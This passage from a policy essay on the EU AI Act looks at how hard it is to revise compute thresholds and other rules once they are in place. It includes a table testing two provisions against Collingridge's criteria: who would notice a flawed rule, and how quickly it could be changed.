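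The AI Act is creating some of these interests now. Companies will pay to have their systems assessed against the new standards, and the assessing organizations will hire staff to do the work. If a standard turns out to measure the wrong thing, every company that has passed will have a reason to keep it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research center, sees a related problem in the law's basic design. The AI Act assumes a fairly simple chain from model to product to user, while many companies now combine several models and services in one product. That assumption will become harder to replace as officials produce more guidance and paperwork based on it.

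The survival of the 10^26 threshold may be another example. It outlasted the executive order that introduced it, and California adopted it when the weaknesses of training compute as a measure were well known. But California's legislators may have judged that an imperfect threshold was better than none, and that companies were already used to tracking training compute.

Sunset clauses are probably most useful against low-cost, ineffective rules, because these rules expire unless someone justifies renewing them. A compulsory review is safer for rules that protect against catastrophic harm, since they stay in force while people debate them. Neither device can make up for a rule that was initially too weak. If a threshold misses a dangerous model and the developer publishes its weights, officials can't take the model back, even if they correct the threshold the next day.

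### A short test for a draft rule

Legislators can turn Collingridge's criteria into four questions to ask before they vote on a rule. The table gives the answers for two parts of the AI Act. Someone should be able to answer the questions for any draft without guessing.

| Question | Threshold of 10^25 operations | Ban on AI for sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| What would show that the rule is wrong? | Models below the line prove as capable as those above it, or most models above it prove harmless | The images keep spreading, or developers block lawful pictures, such as medical ones |
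| Who would notice? | The Commission's AI Office and outside researchers; developers only if the rule covers them | Victims, police, and developers of lawful software |
| Who could change it? | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The Parliament and the Council, by amending the law |
| How fast? | Up to six months after the Commission decides, but it had not decided by September 2026 | About eight months, judging by the Omnibus |

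The threshold does worst on the second question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no regulator has an independent technical way to check how much computing power a developer used. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the European unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. A larger unit that had to publish an annual comparison of models just above and just below the threshold would find mistakes sooner. If the Commission also had to respond to each comparison within three months, it would at least have to explain any decision not to act.

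Governments have to be able to revise a rule before a mistake in it can do serious damage. Eight months may be a tolerable wait to fix a badly worded duty to keep records, but it is too long for a rule about publishing model weights. That kind of rule needs an official who can tighten it within days, with legislators reviewing the decision afterwards.
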